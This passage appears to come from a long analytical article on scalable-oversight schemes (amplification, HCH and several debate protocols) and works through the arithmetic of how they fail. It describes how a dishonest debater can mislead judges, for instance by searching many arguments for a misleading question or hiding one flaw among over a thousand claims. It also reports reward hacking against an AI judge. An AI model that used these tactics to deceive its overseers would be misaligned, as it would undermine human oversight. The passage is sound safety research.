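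The effect on ε in the next round follows from the earlier recursion for trees. Let ε_H be the error rate of the person who combines the answers and d the error that training adds. When errors are rare, the model's new error rate is about

ε(next) = ε_H + d + bqε,

where b is the number of sub-questions and q the pass-up probability. Suppose ε_H is 1%, d is 0.5% and bq is 0.5. After many rounds, the error rate settles at 3%. If nine tenths of the person's errors are random slips and training removes all of them, it settles at 1.2%. If bq is 3, errors roughly triple each round whether or not training removes the slips, until the rate levels off. One sceptic of the method suggested using a single round of amplification for this reason, though that would give up most of the capability that the repetition is meant to build.

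Learning the most common answer can also remove rare but valuable responses. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of instructions. Over 100 rounds, the person would have a 63% chance of objecting at least once. A model that always predicts the most likely response would never object, yet it would still be right 99% of the time. However, if a real person would become almost certain to object as the rounds went by, a good model should learn to do the same.

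Christiano points out that training by reward is less sensitive to random failures than imitation. Suppose an overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and fails randomly 1% of the time. The average score of any action then changes by at most 0.01, so a well-trained model should still avoid very bad actions. This protection requires the failures to be random. If the overseer always approves of one kind of harmful action, the average score for that action is wrong by much more than 0.01. A model that learns its rewards imperfectly will also sometimes choose badly, and those mistakes can build up when many copies work together.

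### When the question itself causes the failure

When Christiano republished the proposal in 2019, a reader objected that it assumes a small chance of failure on every input, whereas voting makes answers less reliable on hard questions. The reader also asked how a failure could be all-or-nothing yet unrelated to the question.

Christiano's definition requires a benign agent to be benign on all inputs. He gives the example of a person who, on one day in a million, has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He wants a group of such people to act on that urge on only one day in a billion. In a group of three, the other two must therefore stop the third in all but about one case in 3,000. Adding copies of a person doesn't protect against an argument that persuades that person to sabotage the group, because ten copies would hear the same argument and all be persuaded.

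He calls this second problem security amplification. He proposes splitting questions until each piece is too simple to contain a harmful argument. He felt fairly safe assuming that none of 100 million randomly generated questions could corrupt a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He estimated that ten people could test about two million questions a year, so testing all 100 million would take 500 person-years. Choosing suspicious questions might make the search 10 to 1,000 times as efficient. Splitting questions this way also makes the group less capable. For example, if nobody may see a whole French sentence, the group translates it worse than one person would. One of the awards in *Prize for probable problems* went to the commenter eric_langlois for an objection to security amplification.

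The reader's question about all-or-nothing failures is particularly relevant to trained models, because their failures often come from unusual inputs, which affect every copy alike. The discussion under *are there lessons from high reliability engineering for agi* compares this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and perhaps 10% reliable in cold rain. To get even roughly independent draws from Christiano's pool, a designer would have to train several models separately, and even these might fail on the same inputs.

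### Rival teams and a misunderstood question

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a discussion of his research plan that HCH would fail for much the same reasons as real bureaucracies. He said that good ways to divide a problem are hard to find, and that people without background knowledge cannot tell who has done a good job. Joe Collman replied that these problems mostly make HCH inefficient, which matters little for an idealised tree. He said the tree could devote over 99% of its effort to robustness, with many teams that try different approaches, criticise one another and fail more often than they succeed.

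At 99%, the 1,111 steps of the running example would take about 111,000 judgments, or 100 per step. Independent slips require far fewer, since a lead-by-three vote handles them with about three judgments per step. The extra effort would therefore have to reduce errors that most judges share, and Wentworth doubted that it would. Someone who cannot distinguish real expertise from prestigious fakery probably cannot tell which advisers can, and asking more advisers only repeats the problem. The person at the top must also decide to devote effort to robustness and know how to make that effort useful.

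Wentworth added that defenders answer each problem by saying that the people in the tree would do something sensible, and he wanted a complete list of these sensible things in advance. Collman answered that the scheme relies on judgment because nobody can write that list. He was "pretty confident" that a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and access to HCH would find what it needed, and thought that anyone who relies on people has to settle for that. Wentworth replied that access to HCH would not show the team which questions it had forgotten to ask, because the team would have to know those questions already to notice they were missing.

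Rival teams offer some protection here, since one may ask a question that the others forgot. But the team at the top must recognise that the question matters, and Collman's reply does not show that it usually would. He was also less confident about iterated amplification, where such elaborate structures are impractical.

Their other disagreement was about the top-level question. Wentworth argued that if its wording fails to convey what the asker wants, nothing lower in the tree can correct it. Even a careful question in English only approximates the intention behind it. He noted that in software companies, a manager can explain a whole problem in reasonable detail and the developers can still solve the wrong one. Collman proposed passing the question unchanged to many teams before anyone divides it, asking about possible misunderstandings at every step, and giving each judge a link back to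 the question above.

Those measures would help when a judge misreads a well-worded question, as in the earlier mix-up between peak and annual ridership. When the wording is wrong, all the teams receive the same mistake. Suppose 2% of top questions ask for the wrong thing. If clarifying questions reveal 60% of these mistakes, the tree still answers the wrong question 0.8% of the time, however reliable its judges are. The asker also has to be available to answer the clarifying questions, and a simulated copy of the asker can help only if it knows what the original meant.

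### Later work on amplification

No published work appears to have tested Christiano's full scheme, in which three agents discuss a question, vote on their proposals and share a plan. Later work has studied parts of it, mostly on tasks where a program can check the final result.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues come closest. Their system generates several proposals, has AI critics remove bad ones, and then compares the rest in pairs, voting repeatedly on each pair. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks graded by hidden tests. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and the system chose a correct one on 76.4%. It therefore achieved about four fifths of the possible gain, even though different fixes to the same fault may all be correct.

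Selection worked better when the judges knew more about the software. For a fixed set of proposals from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, giving the judges more information raised their advantage over a coin flip from 4 to 9 percentage points and the share of the possible gain they recovered from 24% to 40%. The researchers' theory assumes that repeated comparisons are independent. Under that assumption, a judge with a 4-point advantage needs about 720 comparisons per pair to cut the theory's bound on selection errors tenfold, while a judge with a 9-point advantage needs about 140. Selection could reduce performance when judges systematically preferred worse answers.

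These experiments support Christiano's hope that judges can select among different acceptable answers. They provide little evidence about hostile agents, because the wrong proposals were failed attempts to solve the task, not attempts to fool the judges. The starting failure rate was 33%, far above the 1% or less that Christiano had in mind, and the selected answers still failed on almost a quarter of tasks.

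Another recent scheme replaces the three equal agents with one generator and several checkers. If too few checkers approve an answer, the generator produces a new one. Its designers demonstrated it on a mathematics problem where a model might accept a user's wrong suggestion, and on a customer-service bot with a password it must not reveal. In principle, the scheme can make failures arbitrarily rare, but only if the checkers distinguish good answers from bad well enough.

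The "Reliability amplification" theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) applies to repeated checks whose errors are independent given whether the answer is right. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that taking the majority of repeated independent checks makes a verifier more consistent without changing which answers it tends to accept. A harmful plan that usually passes one check will therefore pass the majority of many checks almost every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open problem how to reliably combine answers from agents that share training data and discuss, delegate or vote.

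## Debate, where an opponent chooses which step is judged

Every remedy so far requires someone to judge each step of the tree at least once. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a person judges only one step. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and narrow their disagreement to a single point that is easy to check.

Suppose Alice claims that a tram would cost less over 30 years than a bus tunnel, and Bob disputes it. Alice supports her claim with ten smaller ones about construction, maintenance and so on. Bob picks the maintenance claim, which he thinks is false, and Alice supports it with ten more. Bob picks the one about the depot, and Alice splits it again. By then they disagree only about the price of a plot of land. The judge can look that up, and whoever is right about it wins the debate.

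In the running example, the debaters consider 30 sub-claims on the way down, and the judge considers one. If Alice's first claim is false and her splits are sound, at least one claim in each set of ten must be false. An opponent who can always find a false one will lead the judge to a false claim at the bottom. The debate then fails only if the judge gets that last question wrong, which happens 1% of the time. Judging all 1,111 steps once would fail over 99.9% of the time under the series rule. Because the judge has only one question to settle, a lead-by-three vote takes few extra judgments, and it lowers the failure rate for independent slips to about one in a million.

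### Searching for a misleading question

The 1% figure is the judges' error rate on questions that nobody picked for their difficulty. In a debate, the debaters together determine the last question, and one of them gains if the judge gets it wrong.

Suppose 1% of possible last questions mislead the judge, and Alice can predict which. She drafts 300 unrelated arguments for a false claim, each with one false point that Bob would have to attack. The chance that at least one of those points misleads the judge is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 69 drafts, the chance is about 50%. This is the series rule with the number of arguments searched in place of the number of steps. To keep Alice's chance to 5%, at most about one question in 5,800 can be misleading if she searches 300 arguments, and about one in 20 million if she searches a million.

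Alice can search only for errors that repeat. She cannot plan on a slip of attention, and a vote corrects most slips anyway. She looks instead for hard questions, where a vote makes an error more likely. Debate therefore works very well when judges' errors are random, but badly when judges share the same errors.

Bob has several replies. He can explain to the judge why the question is misleading, for instance by showing the city's accounts when a newspaper has printed a false price. He can ask for another round to split the misleading question into plainer ones. If Alice's argument has two unrelated false points, he can choose which one to challenge, so Alice needs both to mislead the judge. If each has a 1% chance of misleading the judge, both will do so in only one argument out of 10,000, and a search of 300 arguments will find one about 3% of the time.

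But a careful liar will try to leave only one false point. If Bob's explanations undo 90% of misleading questions, a liar who searches 300 arguments still has a 26% chance of finding a misleading question that survives. To lower that chance to 5%, Bob's explanations would have to undo about 98% of misleading questions.

Training a model to win a judge's approval is a search of this kind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a single model on rewards from an AI judge, using mathematics problems with known answers. The rewards kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate could mitigate this. The researchers could see the fall in accuracy because they knew the answers, which someone overseeing harder work would not.

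Other experiments suggest that judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), this mistake made up at least 70% of the AI judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings. Human judges may respond better to an opponent's objections than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference, and that people who began with low confidence gained the most.

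### Flaws that neither side can find

The opponent can direct the judge to a false claim only if he knows which claim is false, and Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that he may not. They had people debate physics questions in front of lay judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an obfuscated argument was possible for every physics question they were studying.

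A debater can support a wrong answer with a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends the sub-claim, and the step from it to the answer, in the same way.

Formal logic gives an exact version. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second assertion is false. If A is false, only the first is, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Alice can keep splitting claims using new coin-flip claims, chosen so that a true claim yields two true ones and a false claim yields one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. Unless Bob knows more about the coin-flip claims than she does, he can say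 only that each of the 1,024 has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

A dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument with 1,024 claims. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts every step, and another who slightly doubts each one. Random checks do little to separate the two cases, because finding the single flaw with 95% probability takes checks on 973 of the 1,024 claims. A judge with a 1% error rate would also reject about ten true claims, so each check needs a vote. Debate then saves almost no work compared with judging the whole tree.

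The physics debates show how small doubts favour a dishonest critic even in shorter arguments. Barnes and Christiano give two honest arguments, each with around 30 claims, though less than half of the tree is written out. The largest disagreement about a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. If each of the 30 claims had an independent 4% chance of being false, the chance that all were true would be only 29%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a final claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

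A judge could sometimes recognise the trick. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number has no prime factors, arguing that it has none below some value X and none above it. A standard test shows that she is wrong, but saying which half is false would amount to factoring the number. Bob can point out that factoring is known to be hard, so his failure to find the flaw proves nothing. In physics, he may have only a feeling, from having solved many problems, that Alice's approach is messy. One reader suggested debating whether the argument used this trick. The researchers agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that such feelings would be hard to justify in that debate too.

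They concluded that an argument deserves trust only if random checks would expose its flaws. This requires an argument small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many. If the conclusion fails only when at least 10% of the final claims are false, then 29 random checks of a failed argument will find a false claim at least 95% of the time, however long the argument is. But they believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind, because experts are often justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to explain why in steps a layperson could verify.

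Amplification has the same weakness. A tree can include sub-questions that the model cannot answer, and an overseer who has not inspected the whole tree cannot always tell it apart from one that works.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out her entire argument in steps that the judge could check. Bob, who can predict the judge's answers, reads the whole argument and names one faulty step. The judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the number of human judgments then stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the argument's length, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person could therefore supervise the drafting of a long contract by reading a few disputed sentences.

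Human judges sometimes disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treated each answer as random. In their example, a researcher reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out any with clear methodological flaws. Alice says a rater would find such a flaw in a particular study with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, many raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

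This lets Alice tell many small lies. In an argument of T steps, she can misstate every probability by about 1/T. No single misstatement is noticeable, but together they can change the result. The theorem therefore requires that if no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments then grows with K².

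For a task in which any error spoils the result, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method saves nothing. K is smaller when errors are absorbed along the way. In the running example, the earlier recursion implies that K is at least about 2 if a wrong answer spoils its parent 5% of the time, and at least about 40 if it does so 30% of the time. The tree with the 30% rate would need about 450 times as many judgments as the tree with the 5% rate.

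Taken literally, the published constants require a lot of human judgments even when K = 1. Raters' answers must match Alice's figure to within a sixth of a percentage point, and the protocol collects about 20 million answers to check this. The debate then favours the correct side at least 60% of the time, so reaching 95% takes a majority vote over about 65 debates. The theorem is more useful for showing how the required work grows than as a procedure to follow.

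It also covers only noise, because whatever raters tend to say counts as the truth. If a question misleads most of them, their wrong answer counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when judges are wrong on some subset of questions.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning can be quite short while the version a person could check is far too long to write out. When that happens, Alice and Bob have to go back to following one path down the tree.

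### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until a person judges the last claim. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob was, provided she got the direction right. She also gets a reward when his estimates in one round do not fit the estimate he gave in the round before.

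Suppose one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again, he is off by one point in the next round and a tenth of a point in the one after. She earns almost nothing and his low estimate of her original claim stands, so Bob wins if neither of them can locate a flaw.

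Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice by spreading small doubts over ten true claims. The method therefore protects only arguments that small doubts cannot overturn, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. Take the correct answers to the sub-questions at one node, and let each be wrong with probability at most x. The argument is ρ-stable at that node if, for every x,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρx.

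The errors may depend on one another in any way. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims to hold, and all ten do. Each claim can be false 10% of the time without any two being false together. The conclusion is then always wrong, so ρ is 10. This is the union bound from the first section. Suppose instead that a claim rests on a majority of published studies, and two thirds support it. To overturn it, an opponent must discredit a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4.

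Stability is a much stricter test than the earlier calculations for independent errors because it allows for the worst kind of shared error. When eleven answers each had an independent 1% error rate, a nine-to-two majority failed about once in a million cases. Its ρ is 2.25, so at the same error rate it can fail up to 2.25% of the time if the errors are dependent.

Let d be the number of levels below the root. If Alice is honest, can answer every sub-question and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she answers some questions wrongly, Bob can limit her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share she answers correctly. Honesty therefore earns Alice a higher payoff, but the difference is small. In a tree with three levels below the root, the minimum expected payoff for honesty is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

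Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice will answer almost all questions correctly if training settles into an equilibrium, but the conditions are demanding. To guarantee 99% correct answers with three levels and a ρ of 4, the proof requires that the argument be unstable on at most about one question in 128,000, and that it contain something Alice cannot answer on at most about one in 128,000. Bob also has to do more work than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q sub-claims. This term is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

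Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that fail the test, since one false lemma can invalidate the whole proof. Any long argument in which every step must be correct fails for the same reason, as does one that rests on a majority of 50 to 49. Alice may know such an argument is correct and still lose the debate, unless she can find a stable argument for the same conclusion. The researchers accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish sound unstable arguments from unsound ones. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

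A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem. Guan and Hou describe *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end test of the protocol. They trained language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they still present their results as a study of misaligned incentives.

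### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into sub-questions and answers every one. If Bob can show that the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit, he wins at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from how the answers combine, so he never has to know which claims are false.

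Bob picks at random among the two thirds of the studies that Alice says are in favour. If her conclusion is wrong, at least a quarter of those claims must be false, so he has at least a 25% chance of picking a false one. In general, if his chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, a debate with d levels catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

The next table applies this to a three-level tree, assuming Alice's answers have the same pattern at every node. The last column is the number of debates that guarantees a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer.

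| How the answers combine | ρ | Chance per debate | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must hold, and Alice says they do | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Majority of eleven, six to five | 6 | 1 in 216 | 646 |
| Majority of many, two thirds in favour | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| Majority of eleven, nine to two | 2.25 | 1 in 11 | 33 |
| All ten must hold, and Alice says exactly one fails | 1 | certain | 1 |

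In the first row, random debates are worse than checking all 1,000 leaves. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it must request human judgments one at a time. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgments. Unlike the 2025 protocol, Li and colleagues' protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the other debater does.

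However, the series rule applies again when the debate is repeated. If an honest Alice must win 191 debates, each decided by a judge who errs 1% of the time, she loses at least one 85% of the time. A lead-by-three vote on the last question of each debate lowers this to about 0.02%, but only if the judges' errors are independent. The theory assumes the judge's answers are correct, so it offers no protection when Alice builds her argument around a question that misleads everyone.

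### Letting the opponent overwrite the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that judges are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, the opponent, may then overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that share. If Alice can still win, her argument did not depend on any particular small set of answers. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, she wins exactly when some argument for her claim is robust to that many errors. Irving was less sure what happens when their computing power is realistically limited.

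Bob cannot write down a list covering every possible question, so the protocol uses a saved copy of him, called Cliff:

1. The debaters receive the question, and the system saves Cliff.
2. Someone samples questions and asks Cliff which he would overwrite, to confirm that he stays within ε. Cliff returns to his saved state after each one, so he cannot adapt his answers.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual. If a question for the judge comes up that Cliff would overwrite, Bob decides the answer.

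Few deep arguments survive this. Suppose every node of a three-level tree takes a majority, with two thirds in favour. Bob can reverse the root by reversing a sixth of its children, a sixth of the children of each of those, and a sixth of the leaves below each of those. That is one leaf in 216, or 0.46%, so an ε of 1% defeats the argument. With nine-to-two majorities he needs 4.8% of the leaves, so Alice wins at the same ε. The scheme is closely related to stability, as Li and colleagues note in discussing similar work. If the conclusion at a node survives any share ε of wrong answers, its ρ is at most about 1/ε.

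These figures measure ε on the leaves of one debate, but Irving points out that there are at least two distributions of questions to measure it on, the natural distribution that people normally receive and the one that trained debaters put to the judge. Debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely receive, so judges who do well on ordinary questions may do badly in debates. The second distribution is at least observable, but the error rate on it may be far above 1% because one debater has been looking for mistakes, and the rate can change whenever the debaters train further.

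Wei Dai, whose objections to amplification won the prize mentioned earlier, raised a problem with the natural distribution. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will ever stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give. Bob can overwrite all the relevant ones, and Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. The same could happen with human judges. If people normally receive a million different questions equally often, an ε of 1% lets Bob overwrite 10,000 answers, which is ten times the number of leaves in the tree from the running example.

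Wei Dai also asked how anyone could determine ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving's reply addressed this question but not the oracle. He suggested first that teams with more expertise and more time could sometimes produce better answers, which would give some idea of the judges' error rate if the distribution is known. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly, though he admitted that this was not a great option. This method finds the highest ε at which the system can still do useful work, which may be lower than the judges' actual error rate. If judges are wrong on 3% of questions and useful work stops at an ε of 1%, the project would set ε below 1% without learning from the procedure that this was too low.

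Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to describing human error with a single number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. A question that misleads one judge in a hundred when a colleague asks it may mislead many more when a skilled debater does.
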